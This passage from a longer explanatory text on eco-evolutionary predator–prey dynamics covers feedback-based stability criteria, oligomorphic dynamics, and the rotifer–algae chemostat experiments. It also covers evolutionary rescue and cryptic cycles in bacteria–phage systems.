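Cortez examined how the amount of variation changes the balance between feedbacks. He defined a feedback by letting some variables change while holding the others at equilibrium. For instance, holding the trait fixed isolates the ecological feedback between predators and prey, and holding both population sizes fixed isolates the evolutionary feedback of the trait on itself.

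In a model with three variables, such as N, P and x, stability depends on C₁, C₂ and C₃, the sums of the feedbacks that involve one, two and three variables. Stabilising feedbacks count as positive. The equilibrium is stable if all three sums are positive and C₁ × C₂ is greater than C₃. V multiplies every feedback that includes the evolving trait, so more variation gives those feedbacks more weight. Cortez finds that when variation is high in one species, the feedbacks involving that species' trait have the strongest effects. When variation is low in both species, purely ecological feedbacks are also among the strongest.

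Less intuitively, he found that populations can cycle even when every feedback is stabilising. If C₁ = 0.5, C₂ = 1 and C₃ = 0.8, all three sums are positive, but C₁ × C₂ is 0.5, which is less than C₃, so the equilibrium is unstable. A feedback through three variables takes time to act, so a strong correction can arrive after the deviation has reversed.

In theory, therefore, the effect of more genetic variation can vary, and experiments have found both stabilising and destabilising effects. Cortez describes a rotifer–algae system that settled to a steady state when the algae had little genetic variation and cycled when they had more. In another rotifer–algae system, more variation among the algae was stabilising. Algal defence evolved at both levels of variation in both systems, so neither experiment compared evolution with its absence. In a third system, of bacteria and the ciliates (single-celled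 predators) that eat them, more variation among the predators was destabilising.

*Destabilizing evolutionary and eco-evolutionary feedbacks drive empirical eco-evolutionary cycles* (Cortez, Patel and Schreiber, 2020) attributes cycles in real systems to feedbacks that involve evolution. Cortez's 2018 model includes the case where predators and prey both evolve, which can produce cycles where the predators peak before the prey.

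### Populations with several clusters

All of these equations for the mean trait work poorly for the earlier sections' pond of tough and tender algal clones. If the tender clone is scored 0 and the tough clone 1, the mean trait is the tough clone's share f, and the variance V is f(1 − f). The variance is 0.09 when the tough clone makes up 10% of the cells, 0.25 at 50% and 0.01 at 99%. With a growth advantage of 0.3 per day, the tough clone goes from 10% to 60% in about nine days. An equation that kept V at 0.09 would put this change at more than 18 days, and the clone's share would exceed 100% after 34 days.

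*Extending eco-evolutionary theory with oligomorphic dynamics* (Lion, Sasaki and Boots, 2023) compares the established approaches and recommends a newer one, oligomorphic dynamics, which Sasaki and Dieckmann introduced in 2011. "Oligomorphic" means "having a few forms", and the method describes a population as a few clusters of similar individuals.

| Approach | What it follows | What it assumes | What it leaves out |
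|---|---|---|---|
| Population genetics | The share of each type | A limited number of distinct types | Gradual change within a type |
| Quantitative genetics | The mean trait | A narrow distribution with one peak and constant variance | Lopsided distributions and splits into several groups |
| Adaptive dynamics | The trait values of one or a few residents | Rare mutations and settled populations | Rapid evolution from standing variation |
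| Oligomorphic dynamics | The share, mean and variance of each cluster | A few narrow clusters, usually of asexual organisms | Interbreeding between clusters |

Each cluster i has a share fᵢ of the population, a mean trait xᵢ and a variance Vᵢ. If the clusters are narrow and roughly bell-shaped, these change approximately as follows:

dfᵢ/dt = fᵢ × (growth rate of cluster i − average growth rate)

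dxᵢ/dt = Vᵢ × (slope of the growth rate at xᵢ)

dVᵢ/dt = Vᵢ² × (curvature of the growth rate at xᵢ) + new variation from mutation

The growth rates depend on current population sizes and on the environment, both of which have their own equations. In narrow clusters, the variances change even more slowly than the means because their rate of change depends on the square of Vᵢ.

Evolutionary branching shows why the variance needs its own equation. At a branching point, individuals on both sides of the mean grow faster than those at the mean, so the curvature is positive. If the curvature is 1 and mutation is negligible, a cluster with a variance of 0.04 takes 12.5 units of time to double its variance, while one with a variance of 0.0004 takes 1,250. Adaptive dynamics can also predict that the population will split, but only when variation is vanishingly small.

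Lion and colleagues cite skewed and many-peaked trait distributions in wild populations as evidence that a single bell curve is often too restrictive. But following more clusters means estimating more starting values and growth rates, so a simpler model may be better if the trait distribution has one clear peak.

Theorists still use the older methods where they suit the problem. *Niche construction as an emerging phenomenon* (2026) treats changes in population size as fast and both evolution and environmental change as slow, so the dominant species settles at the population size that the current environment supports. If part of the environment also changes quickly, the method can treat that part and the population as settling together.

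By contrast, *Diffusion-induced instabilities promote cooperation in eco-evolutionary networks* (2026) models the numbers of cooperators and defectors without assuming that either evolution or population change is slow. Each type reproduces at a rate of S × (F + β), where S is the available space, F is its payoff from the game and β is a baseline birth rate. Both types have the same death rate. The cooperators' share p therefore changes at a rate of p(1 − p) × S × (cooperators' payoff − defectors' payoff). If the available space falls by half, selection between the two types slows by half. Population size, which the Hawk–Dove calculation omitted, therefore affects how fast the shares change in this model.

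### Why sexual reproduction can keep the variance constant

Constant variance is a better assumption for many sexual populations than for the two clones in the pond. The usual justification is the infinitesimal model, which the geneticist Ronald Fisher proposed in the early twentieth century for traits with very many small genetic effects. A child's trait is the average of its parents' traits plus a random amount from the shuffling of their genes. Averaging halves the variance, and the shuffling adds a fixed amount, σ²/2:

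variance in the next generation = V/2 + σ²/2

Without selection, the variance settles at σ². If selection halves this variance, it recovers to 75% of σ² in one generation and 87.5% in two. Sexual reproduction can therefore restore the variance while the mean trait continues to change.

Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Eco-evolutionary dynamics of trait-structured, sexually reproducing interacting populations*, study a predator and its prey when the variance from gene shuffling is small. They derive that the prey's traits come to follow an approximately normal distribution with constant variance, and that one equation describes how their mean changes. This gives the standard equations a firmer basis in that setting, but the result does not extend to asexual algae or to a trait that depends mainly on one gene.

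Traits can also depend on one gene with a large effect and many genes with small effects. Dekens, Otto and Calvez (2022), in *The best of both worlds*, modelled such a trait in two habitats that favour opposite values, with migration between them. If the two habitats mirror each other and only the large-effect gene matters, both of its variants persist for as long as the population does. When the small-effect genes can evolve too, the two variants quickly reach a balance, but slow changes in the small-effect genes can then upset it and eliminate one variant. A model of the fast changes alone would miss this loss. It can happen even under strong selection, which should favour keeping both variants, and simulations of individual organisms confirmed the result.

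### Random births and deaths

The equations so far have no randomness, but small populations also change through genetic drift, in which the shares of different types shift because some individuals happen to leave more offspring. Drift can be much stronger than expected from the number of individuals. Yamamichi and colleagues cite an experiment with caged fruit flies in which drift was as strong as in an ideal population about one-tenth the size, because a few flies did most of the breeding. In a Florida scrub jay population, the ten most productive birds produced more nestlings than the 200 least productive ones.

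Chance can also favour one type consistently. *A stochastic field theory for the evolution of quantitative traits* (Bhat, 2024) derives equations for finite populations that combine this effect, called noise-induced selection, with ordinary selection, drift and eco-evolutionary feedback. Suppose one type has birth and death rates of 1 per year each and another has rates of 3 per year each, so neither tends to grow. The type with slower turnover fluctuates less, and its share tends to rise as if it had a growth advantage of 4/N per year, where N is the total population. This advantage is 4% per year in a population of 100 and negligible in a population of a million.

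Randomness can even sustain a cycle around a stable equilibrium. In the second two-variable example, oscillations shrink by about 5% per unit of time when V is 1, but random births and deaths keep starting new ones, so a finite population may never stop fluctuating. The fluctuations are strongest near the system's natural frequency.

Shih and Goldenfeld (2014), in *Path integral calculation for emergence of rapid evolution from demographic stochasticity*, modelled nutrients, vulnerable prey, defended prey and predators, with random births and deaths. In one simulation, the predators at first peaked a quarter of a cycle after the vulnerable prey. After a mutation introduced defended prey, which came to dominate, the delay grew to about half a cycle. Random births and deaths were enough to sustain these cycles, without the detailed assumptions about feeding that earlier models had used. Regular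 cycles in a small population are therefore not enough to show that its equilibrium is unstable. All the types coexisted under a narrower range of conditions than in models without randomness, because chance fluctuations could eliminate a rare type.

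## Rotifer and algae experiments that switched prey evolution on and off

In the models above, heritable variation can change whether predator and prey populations cycle and how far apart their peaks are. The best-known test with living organisms came from biologists at Cornell University, who had originally set out to test a predator–prey model that didn't include evolution.

### The chemostat

A chemostat is a vessel with a constant inflow of fresh growth medium and an equal outflow that carries away some of the organisms. The Cornell chemostats were 380 ml glass vessels kept at 25 °C under constant light. The predator was the rotifer *Brachionus calyciflorus*, and the prey was *Chlorella vulgaris*, a single-celled green alga whose growth was limited by nitrogen. Jones and Ellner (2004), in *Evolutionary tradeoff and equilibrium in an aquatic predator-prey system*, explain that wild rotifers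 sometimes reproduce sexually, but the resulting eggs wash out of a chemostat before they hatch, so the laboratory rotifers evolved to be entirely asexual. The algae are also asexual, so they evolve as the proportions of different clones change.

The experimenters control the nitrogen concentration of the inflow and the dilution rate, which is the daily volume of inflow divided by the volume of the culture. At a dilution rate of 0.69 per day, the outflow alone would halve the algal population each day, so the algae must double daily to maintain their numbers, even without losses to rotifers.

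Fussmann, Ellner and colleagues (2000), in *Crossing the Hopf Bifurcation in a Live Predator-Prey System*, ran 18 trials lasting 16 to 120 days. Their model tracked nitrogen, algae, fertile rotifers and all rotifers, and it correctly predicted the kind of behaviour that occurred. With little nitrogen in the inflow, the populations were steady at low and high dilution rates and cycled at intermediate ones. In one chemostat, the populations were steady at a dilution rate of 1.15 per day and began to cycle when the experimenters lowered it to 0.95. In all four trials with more than six times as much nitrogen, the rotifers ate the algae down to very low densities and then died out.

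But the model got the timing of the cycles wrong. The real cycles were much longer than predicted, and the two populations were almost exactly out of phase, with rotifers scarcest when algae were most abundant. The model predicted the usual delay of a quarter of a cycle. Jones and Ellner also describe long periods when algae were abundant but rotifers stayed scarce, after which the rotifers multiplied rapidly although the density of algae had hardly changed. The number of algae alone could not explain this change in rotifer growth, so something else about the algae had to be changing.

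### Four explanations for the delay

Shertzer, Ellner and colleagues (2002), in *Predator-Prey Cycles in an Aquatic Microcosm*, turned four possible explanations into modified versions of the model and compared each with the chemostat data:

- **Egg viability.** Rotifers that find little food lay eggs that are less likely to hatch, which could hold their numbers down after the algae have recovered.
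- **Food chemistry.** Algae are less nutritious when nitrogen is scarce, as it is when the algae are dense.
- **Toxins.** Substances that the rotifers release build up in the chemostat and alter the physiology of the algae.
- **Evolution.** Algae that are harder to eat spread when rotifers are common, and lose ground when rotifers are rare because their defence has a cost.

All four explanations are biologically plausible, but only the model with evolution was compatible with the observations. This supported evolution but did not prove it, since an explanation that nobody had modelled might have fitted equally well. The team could also test a prediction of the evolutionary model. If all the algae belonged to one clone, they could not evolve by changes in clone shares, and the cycles should become short again, with rotifers peaking about a quarter of a cycle after the algae.

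### One clone against many

Takehito Yoshida and colleagues tested this prediction in 2003 by running four trials with a single algal clone and five with several clones each. The single-clone cultures had short cycles, and the rotifers peaked on average 32% of a cycle after the algae. The multi-clone cultures had long cycles and an average lag of 56%. The classical lag is 25%, and at 50% the two populations are exactly out of phase, so removing the genetic variation moved the timing most of the way back to the classical pattern.

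Four of the five multi-clone trials were earlier data, so the team already knew about most of the long cycles when it made its prediction. The real test was whether single-clone cultures would behave differently. Nine trials is also a small number, and an unnoticed change in laboratory conditions could have affected the comparison between new and old trials.

A single clone may differ from a mixture in its average defence as well as being unable to evolve, but the difference in defence is unlikely to explain the difference in timing. In Jones and Ellner's model, rotifers feeding on a single clone with half the food value need twice as many cells to maintain their numbers, but they still respond to those cells in the usual way. A fixed difference in food value therefore does not explain why rotifers would at first fail to grow on a dense algal population and later start growing on it.

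The explanation also requires defence to be costly, because otherwise defended algae would take over for good. Yoshida and colleagues measured the cost by growing algae for many generations either with rotifers ("grazed") or without them ("ungrazed"), and then comparing the two kinds:

| | Grazed algae | Ungrazed algae |
|---|---|---|
| Food value (growth rate of rotifers that eat them, per day) | 1.07 | 1.58 |
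| Competitive ability (growth when nutrients are scarce) | 1.25 | 1.73 |

Rotifers grew 32% more slowly on grazed algae, and grazed algae were 28% worse at competing for nutrients. Yoshida, Hairston and Ellner (2004) describe this trade-off more fully in *Evolutionary trade-off between defence against grazing and competitive ability*. According to Jones and Ellner, the grazed cells were also smaller, and the differences persisted in later generations grown under common conditions, so they were heritable.

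### One full cycle in the multi-clone model

Jones and Ellner's version of the model gives each algal clone i a food value pᵢ between 0 and 1, which is roughly the probability that a rotifer digests a cell it has swallowed instead of ejecting it. If Cᵢ is the density of clone i, B the number of rotifers and N the nitrogen concentration, then:

growth rate of clone i = r × N / (Kᵢ + N) − pᵢ × g − δ

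g = G × B / (K_b + Q), where Q = p₁C₁ + p₂C₂ + …

Here r is the algae's maximum growth rate, δ is the dilution rate, and g is the rate at which rotifers would kill perfectly digestible cells. G sets how much rotifers can eat, and K_b is the amount of digestible food at which they eat half their maximum. Rotifer growth depends on Q, the total amount of digestible food, rather than on the number of cells. Defence reduces algal growth through Kᵢ, the nitrogen concentration at which a clone grows at half its maximum rate. Better-defended clones have a higher Kᵢ, so they need more nitrogen to grow as fast as less-defended ones.

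In one of Jones and Ellner's fitted versions, Kᵢ is 4.3 micromoles per litre for a fully digestible clone (p = 1) and about 13 for the best-defended clone (p = 0.1), which are the tender and tough clones of the earlier pond example. If r is 3.3 per day, the tender clone grows 0.83 per day faster than the tough one when nitrogen is at 4.3 micromoles per litre, but only 0.29 faster when it is at 80. The tough clone's share of the algae rises when the reduction in its death rate, 0.9 × g, exceeds this difference. For that to happen, rotifers must kill tender cells at a rate (g) above 0.92 per day when nitrogen is scarce, but only above 0.32 when it is plentiful. Defence therefore reduces growth less after a rotifer boom, when few algae are left to use up the nitrogen, than it does once the algae have recovered.

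A full cycle then runs as follows:

1. Rotifers are near their peak and algae are near their lowest. Grazing is heavy and nitrogen is plentiful, so the tough clone gains and comes to dominate.
2. Rotifers decline because they cannot digest most of what they swallow. The tough clone leads, and the total number of algae rises.
3. Rotifers are scarce, and the dense algae have used up most of the nitrogen. The tender clone now grows faster and overtakes the tough one, while the total number of algae stays high.
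4. The tender clone leads. Rotifers multiply quickly, at first with little change in the total number of algae, and then eat the algae down. Selection turns back in favour of the tough clone.

The third stage explains the long wait, and the food supply can change substantially during it. With a million tough cells per millilitre, rotifers in this model eat at about 11% of their maximum rate. If 60% of the same number of cells are tender, they eat at about 43%. Rotifer numbers still follow the numbers of digestible algae by roughly a quarter of a cycle, but they are out of phase with the total algal count. Matsuda made a similar distinction between catchable prey and all prey. *Cryptic Population Dynamics* (2007) reports an extreme case in which total prey numbers stay almost constant while rotifer numbers cycle.

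Two clones are often enough to describe the process, even if a culture starts with more. If the first small loss of food value slows an alga's growth the most and each further loss slows it less, selection tends to leave only the clones with the highest and lowest food value. If each further loss slows growth more than the last, intermediate clones can persist.

Jones and Ellner used invasion fitness to calculate which clones would persist in chemostats at a steady state. They did not apply the calculation to chemostats that cycle, which they said require "a totally different analysis". A standard ESS calculation can therefore apply to the same two species at one pump setting but not at another.

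### Tracking the clones directly

Yoshida and colleagues inferred evolution from the numbers of rotifers and algae, because tough and tender *Chlorella* cells are hard to tell apart in a mixed culture. In *Prey evolution on the time scale of predator–prey dynamics* (2006), Meyer, Ellner and colleagues distinguished some pairs of clones by their DNA. They took a sample of the culture, made many copies of a stretch of repetitive DNA that differs between the two clones, and estimated each clone's share from the amount of each version. This let them observe selection on the algae changing direction during ordinary predator–prey dynamics.

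Meyer and colleagues also found how the defence worked. Rotifers swallowed both clones without preference, but far more cells of the defended clone passed through the gut alive. This closely matches how Jones and Ellner had defined food value in the model before the observation was available. It also explains why rotifers surrounded by defended algae can starve even when their guts are full.

In *Form of an evolutionary tradeoff affects eco-evolutionary dynamics in a predator-prey system*, Kasada, Yamamichi and Yoshida (2014) used the same technique to compare two pairs of clones with different trade-offs. The growth rates come from their model, as Kasada describes it in the doctoral thesis *Dynamic change of biological interactions and its consequences in ecological systems*.

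| Pair | Maximum growth, undefended clone (per day) | Maximum growth, defended clone (per day) | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costly defence | 2.96 | 2.36 | The undefended clone almost took over |
| Cheap defence | 1.77 | 1.57 | The clones coexisted in two runs, and the defended clone came to dominate in two |

In the pair of clones where defence gave less protection for each unit of growth lost, the defended clone increased while the rotifers were multiplying. The undefended clone then recovered and came to make up nearly the whole population in the runs that lasted long enough. One of the three runs ended early because bacteria contaminated the medium. In the other pair, where defence gave more protection for the same loss of growth, the defended clone never disappeared.

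Kasada and colleagues think small differences in dilution rate determined the outcome for the pair whose defended clone had little disadvantage, because their model put that pair very close to the border between coexistence and takeover by one clone. They describe the model in their abstract as based on completely independent experiments, which is slightly too strong. They measured the clones' relative digestibility but chose the absolute values to make the model reproduce the observed dynamics. The model's agreement with the experiments is still useful because the same values had to work for both pairs.

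None of these runs ended in lasting cycles, and the model predicted a steady state for both pairs with or without evolution. Genetic variation in prey defence therefore does not always produce long, out-of-phase cycles, and it can change only how the populations reach equilibrium. In the thesis's simulations of the pair with a small trade-off for defence, rotifer density rose smoothly to its final level when either clone was present alone, but overshot that level and then declined when both were present.

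### Changing the amount of variation

Becks, Ellner and colleagues (2010), in *Reduction of adaptive genetic diversity radically alters eco-evolutionary community dynamics*, changed how much heritable variation in defence the prey had, instead of removing it. Their prey was another green alga, *Chlamydomonas reinhardtii*, whose defended types grow in clumps. The experiment matches the rotifer–algae system that, according to Cortez, settles to a steady state when this variation is low and cycles when it is higher.

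In *Chlorella*, the populations cycled with or without variation, but variation changed the length and timing of the cycles. In *Chlamydomonas*, variation determined whether lasting cycles occurred at all, as a higher V could in the two-variable model of the previous section. Becks and colleagues later returned to the *Chlamydomonas* system, and in 2012 estimated how much of the change in rotifer growth came from algal evolution.

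### Prey evolution that rescued the predator

Evolution in the prey can determine whether the predator survives. In Kasada's simulations of the pair of clones in which defence had a large drawback, rotifers died out if they had only the defended clone to eat, but persisted if the undefended clone was present and could spread. As predators become rare, the drawback of defence outweighs its benefit, so edible prey spread and the predators recover. Biologists call this indirect evolutionary rescue, because one species survives as a result of evolution in another.

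Hermann and Becks (2022) tested this in *Change in prey genotype frequency rescues predator from extinction* by adding salt, which killed rotifers but did not significantly affect algal growth at the concentrations they used. They combined three salt concentrations with seven starting shares of a defended *Chlamydomonas* clone, from 0 to 100%, with ten cultures for each combination. The 210 cultures ran for eight days, about four rotifer generations and eight algal generations, which was too short for the rotifers to adapt to the salt.

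At the lowest concentration, 4 millimoles per litre, the rotifers survived in all but one culture. At 5.5, they declined everywhere and survived in fewer than half of the cultures at every starting share. At 5, their survival depended on the defended clone's starting share. All rotifer populations died out when the algae were entirely defended, and all but one did when the defended clone started at 90% or more. Most survived at lower starting shares. When the defended clone started at 70%, rotifer numbers fell for the first few days while the undefended clone increased, and then rose again in many cultures.

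Rescue therefore depended on starting with enough of the undefended clone. If the clone was too rare, it still had an advantage, but the rotifers disappeared before it became common.

The experiment shows the sequence of events well, but it could not include a control in which the algae stayed at 70% defended. Hermann and Becks infer that such a mixture would have been fatal to the rotifers from a model in which they replaced the two clones with a single one of average traits. The controls were single clones, and rotifers also survived on the undefended clone alone, so some cultures that started with few defended algae probably needed no rescue. The study counted a population as extinct if it fell below one rotifer per millilitre by the last day, and a few such populations might have recovered with more time.

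Rescue can also remove much of the variation that made it possible. In some cultures at high mortality, the undefended clone rose to nearly 100% of the algae, which would leave little variation for selection to act on if conditions changed again.

### Could plasticity explain the results?

Many algae can defend themselves without evolving. Some form clumps or grow spines when they detect chemicals from a predator, and lose these defences when the predator is gone. A population of such cells would also become harder to eat as rotifers increased, and in principle this could produce the same delay.

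The single-clone trials are the best evidence against plasticity as the explanation for *Chlorella*. Plasticity does not need genetic differences, so a clone that could switch its defence on and off should have produced long, out-of-phase cycles by itself, but it did not. The heritable differences between grazed and ungrazed algae and the direct measurements of clone shares are also evidence against plasticity. Hermann and Becks use a similar argument for their *Chlamydomonas* clones. Rotifers that had only the defended clone to eat died out at the two higher salt concentrations, so that clone did not lower its defences enough to save them. Earlier work had also found that the difference in form between the *Chlamydomonas* clones remained stable for at least nine generations.

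These arguments apply to the strains in those experiments and don't rule out plasticity elsewhere. In *Phenotypic plasticity influences the eco-evolutionary dynamics of a predator-prey system*, Fischer and colleagues (2014) studied four *Chlamydomonas* strains that differed in growth rate, permanent defence and inducible defence. They compared the strains' proteins with and without rotifers, then tracked each strain's share as pairs competed. One population can therefore contain both kinds of defence, and selection can favour or remove the ability to respond to predators.

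*The effects of rapid evolution and phenotypic plasticity on population dynamics* (Yamamichi 2011) found that plasticity tends to stabilise chemostat populations more than rapid evolution does. Individual cells can change within their lifetime, whereas a shift in the proportions of different clones takes several generations and may come after conditions have changed. A prey population that defends itself only through plasticity is therefore more likely to show steadier numbers than the long cycles seen at Cornell.

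### How artificial is a chemostat?

A chemostat is unusually favourable to rapid evolution. It holds one predator and one prey species under constant light and temperature, with nowhere for the prey to hide. The outflow forces the algae to reproduce quickly, so dozens of generations can fit into a single population cycle. In the later experiments, the researchers also chose distinguishable algal clones that differed in defence. The experiments show what prey evolution can do when suitable variation is present, but provide little evidence of how often lakes contain such variation.

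Even in chemostats, the same rotifer can have ordinary cycles for a long time. Blasius, Rudolf and colleagues (2020), in *Long-term cyclic persistence in an experimental predator–prey system*, kept it with the alga *Monoraphidium minutum* in five experiments, one of which lasted more than a year and about 50 cycles. Cycles averaged only 6.7 days, and when the timing was regular, the rotifers peaked about 26% of a cycle after the algae. Two more experiments with other prey, including *Chlorella vulgaris*, also had stretches of ordinary cycles.

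These results are consistent with the single-clone trials. They resemble the model's predictions for prey that lack useful variation in defence, although Blasius and colleagues' case for classical cycles does not depend on knowing the algae's genetic make-up. The results also count against the idea that fast evolution is inevitable, because the classical timing kept returning even though fifty cycles gave new defensive mutations plenty of opportunity to appear and spread.

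The timing was irregular for about a third of the total time in the five main experiments, and the reason is less clear. Bengfort, Velzen and Gaedke (2017) had noted that neither classical models nor models with prey evolution alone predict such interruptions, and they doubted that environmental noise could cause them under such controlled conditions. Blasius and colleagues reproduced the interruptions by adding randomness to a model without evolution. When they supplied nutrients in regular pulses, the irregular periods disappeared. Chance is therefore the better-supported explanation at present, but small heritable differences in both species could still contribute.

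The artificial conditions also make the experiments informative. *Challenges for Complex Microbial Ecosystems*, a review, cites an analysis in which about a third of wild populations fluctuated and the rest were stable. It notes that very few studies have described a wild population's dynamics, identified the cause and reproduced the pattern with a model. In a lake, weather, disease, other predators and the seasons could lengthen a cycle. The Cornell team could hold these constant and change only the number of algal clones.

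## Cycles hidden by rapid evolution

*Cryptic Population Dynamics*, by Yoshida and colleagues, describes several long chemostat runs with rotifers and many algal clones. The Cornell team expected the rotifers and algae to cycle out of phase. The rotifers cycled, but the number of algae hardly changed. The team calls this pattern cryptic because someone who only counted the two species would conclude that they did not interact.

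### Steady algae and cycling rotifers

One run began with a dense mixture of algal clones and a few rotifers. The algae declined and then stayed scarce, while rotifer numbers rose and fell much as they do in an ordinary evolution-driven cycle. Judging by separate measurements of how fast rotifers feed and algae grow, these changes in rotifer numbers should have been large enough to change algal numbers too.

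Another run is more informative because the population cycles changed partway through. The team again started with several algal clones but added rotifers only on day 12. Three short cycles followed, with the rotifers peaking a quarter of a cycle after the algae. Between days 45 and 55, although the experimenters had not changed the conditions, the algae dropped to a low, steady level, and the rotifers' cycle became smaller and lengthened from about 12 days to about 16.5.

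Evolution could explain this. Before the rotifers arrived, the dense algae were short of nitrogen, so the clone that competed best for it probably took over. That would have left a nearly uniform population, which has ordinary cycles. Each rotifer peak would then have favoured a rare defended clone until it was common enough to change the dynamics. Jones and Ellner (2007), in *Effects of rapid prey evolution on predator-prey cycles*, suggest that a defended type may instead have arisen by mutation. Nobody tracked the algal clones in these runs, so the evolutionary explanation is an inference, and we cannot tell whether the defended type was already present or arose by mutation.

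Contamination could produce a similar pattern if the rotifers were living on some other food. This is unlikely, because the team saw no other species under the microscope and a particle counter found only one peak, at the size of algal cells.

### Bacteria with a marked resistant strain

The direct evidence comes from the bacterium *Escherichia coli* and bacteriophage T4, a virus that acts as the predator by multiplying inside the bacteria and killing them. Bohannan and Lenski (1999), in *Effect of prey heterogeneity on the response of a model food chain*, grew the two together in chemostats, and Yoshida and colleagues used their data to test the explanation.

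In two of the runs, phage and a sensitive strain of bacteria went through one or two cycles together. After about 75 hours, the experimenters added a resistant strain. The total number of bacteria then levelled off, within the error of the counts, while phage density kept fluctuating by a factor of about 100,000.

The experimenters could count the two strains separately because the resistant strain carried a marker: it could not live on the sugar arabinose. This made no difference in the chemostat, where the bacteria fed on glucose, but it meant that only sensitive cells formed colonies on arabinose plates. To count resistant cells, the experimenters first mixed a sample with enough phage to kill the sensitive ones. The sensitive strain's share of the bacteria cycled in step with changes in phage density. This close link is visible in a plot of phage against the sensitive share, but not in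 a plot of phage against total bacteria.

Resistant cells had lost part of the surface molecule that T4 attaches to. This made them completely safe from the phage but worse at competing for glucose. Unlike some other phages, T4 does not evolve to overcome this resistance, so bacterial evolution alone was enough to produce the pattern.

In two other runs, the experimenters added no resistant strain, but one arose later by mutation. The total number of bacteria became steady and the phage cycles lengthened only after this strain became common, so the age of the culture cannot explain these changes. However, the resistant bacteria had no marker, so the experimenters could not track each strain's share of the population once resistance was common.

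The evidence that the two strains offset each other is weaker. In most runs, sensitive bacteria became so rare that even large changes in their number did not measurably change the total. In one run, they increased noticeably while phage were scarce, and the resistant strain declined by almost the same amount. Bohannan and Lenski themselves concluded that invulnerable prey can shift the balance between control of the bacteria by predators and control by the food supply.

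### A model with two clones

To find out when a cryptic cycle should occur, Yoshida and colleagues used a general model of one predator and two prey clones. Let N₁ be the number of defended prey, N₂ the number of vulnerable prey, N their total and P the number of predators:

dN₁/dt = N₁ × [f(N, P, θ₁) − p₁ × g(Q) × P]

dN₂/dt = N₂ × [f(N, P, θ₂) − g(Q) × P]

dP/dt = P × [Q × g(Q) − d]

- f is a clone's growth rate apart from predation. It falls as the total number of prey rises.
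- θ₁ and θ₂ are the numbers at which each clone would settle if it lived alone without predators. The difference θ₂ − θ₁, which measures the cost of defence, is called ε.
- p₁ and Q = p₁N₁ + N₂ are the food value of defended prey and the total usable food, as in the chemostat model, with the food value of vulnerable prey set to 1.
- g(Q) is the rate at which one predator kills each vulnerable prey, and d is the predators' death rate.

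The model assumes that the clones compete for exactly the same resources, so crowding depends only on their total abundance. This assumption is reasonable for clones of one species but usually wrong for two species. The model also assumes that predators do not pick out the vulnerable prey, which Meyer and colleagues had confirmed for the rotifers.

Cryptic cycles require three conditions:

1. The predators and the vulnerable clone would cycle if the defended clone were absent.
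2. The defence works well, so p₁ is far below 1.
3. The defence is cheap, so ε is small.

*Rapid contemporary evolution and clonal food web dynamics* (Jones, Becks and colleagues, 2012) shows that whether two prey clones coexist, and whether they cycle with their predator, depends on how well the defended clone is protected. In its chemostat example, both clones persist and cycle with the predator when p₁ is about 0.1 or less (higher values mean weaker defence), and coexist at a steady state when it is about 0.14. With weaker defence, the vulnerable clone dies out, and above about 0.3 the predator and the defended clone go through ordinary cycles. Better defence in one clone therefore helps the other survive, because it keeps predators scarce.

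Two preliminary chemostat runs with *Chlamydomonas* agree with part of this pattern. In one, about 100,000 algal cells per millilitre were just enough for rotifers to maintain their numbers, and the system became steady. In the other, the algae came from a population that had lived with rotifers for months, and rotifers declined even at 200,000 cells per millilitre. This second run, with the better-defended algae, had evolution-driven cycles, as the model predicts.

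The cost of defence determines whether the cycle is visible. If the cost is high, the defended clone cannot invade, and the vulnerable clone and the predators go through ordinary cycles. At a lower cost, both clones persist, and total prey numbers cycle out of phase with predator numbers. As the cost approaches zero, the swings in total prey almost vanish. At exactly zero, the vulnerable clone has no advantage, and the predators die out at the model's equilibrium.

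### How the clones cancel out

Density compensation occurs when one clone increases by about as much as the other declines. Suppose a population of 990 prey has 300 vulnerable and 690 defended individuals, and each defended individual provides predators with only 0.05 times as much usable food as a vulnerable one (p₁ = 0.05). If predators reduce the vulnerable clone to 100 while the defended clone grows to 880, the total prey population falls by only 1%, to 980, but the predators' usable food falls by 57%, from 334.5 units to 144. Predator numbers can therefore change a great deal while the total number of prey stays nearly constant.

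The total number of prey stays steady because both clones use the same resources and can reach nearly the same number. If predators remove some vulnerable prey, the remaining prey have more food and soon restore the total, whichever clone they belong to. Crowding affects both clones almost equally, so it doesn't restore their proportions. These change slowly, because only predation and the defended clone's slight competitive disadvantage alter them.

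This model therefore has an unusual separation of timescales, in which total prey numbers settle quickly while the clones' shares and the number of predators both change slowly. An ecologist could treat the total number of prey as settled, but not the number of predators.

Within each cycle, the vulnerable clone peaks first, the predators a quarter of a cycle later, and the defended clone a quarter of a cycle after that. Yoshida and colleagues call this a "predator–trait cycle" because predators reduce the prey's average food value instead of its numbers.

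### How the cycle depends on the cost of defence

Jones and Ellner calculated how large the swings become when ε is small. They started at the equilibrium where both clones and the predator coexist, and approximated the equations as linear near it. If each clone's swing has a size of about 1, the sizes and timing of the swings are approximately:

defended prey: 1

vulnerable prey: −1 − i × B√ε

predators: i × C√ε

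total prey: −i × B√ε

B and C are positive constants. The minus sign before the 1 puts the two clones half a cycle apart, and i, the square root of −1, represents a quarter-cycle shift. Total prey is the sum of the two clones, so the two 1s cancel, leaving only the small term with √ε. If each clone rises and falls by 100 individuals and B√ε is 0.1, total prey rises and falls by only 10.

The predators' swing is also proportional to √ε, but their average number is proportional to ε, so the swing relative to the average is proportional to 1/√ε, which is large when ε is small. The average is so low because, at equilibrium, predation on the vulnerable clone only has to cancel that clone's small growth advantage.

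Cycles also become longer as defence reduces prey growth less. Changes in predator numbers alter the clones' shares at a rate proportional to ε, while the clones' shares alter predator growth at a rate that doesn't depend on ε. The cycle frequency is proportional to the square root of the product of these two rates, and therefore to √ε.

| Quantity | Proportional to | If the cost of defence falls to a quarter |
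|---|---|---|
| Average number of predators | ε | Falls to a quarter |
| Swing in total prey, for a given swing in the clones | √ε | Halves |
| Predators' swing relative to their average, for a given swing in the clones | 1/√ε | Doubles |
| Length of the cycle | 1/√ε | Doubles |

This proof applies only to small cycles near the equilibrium, so it guarantees a cryptic cycle only where the equilibrium has just become unstable. Yoshida and colleagues extended the result to larger cycles with simulations that used rates estimated for the rotifers and algae. They gave the defended clone a half-saturation constant for nitrogen 5% higher than the vulnerable clone's. Predator numbers varied nearly twofold, the prey's average food value varied moderately, and total prey numbers varied very little, which is the order the calculation predicts.

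They also simulated sexual prey whose defence depended on one gene. The total prey population again stayed nearly constant when prey with one copy of the defence allele had half the cost and 30% of the benefit of full defence. When these prey had more of the benefit, the cycles in predators and gene frequencies became much smaller. Cryptic cycles can occur with sexual reproduction, but they depend more on the details of the trade-off between cost and benefit.

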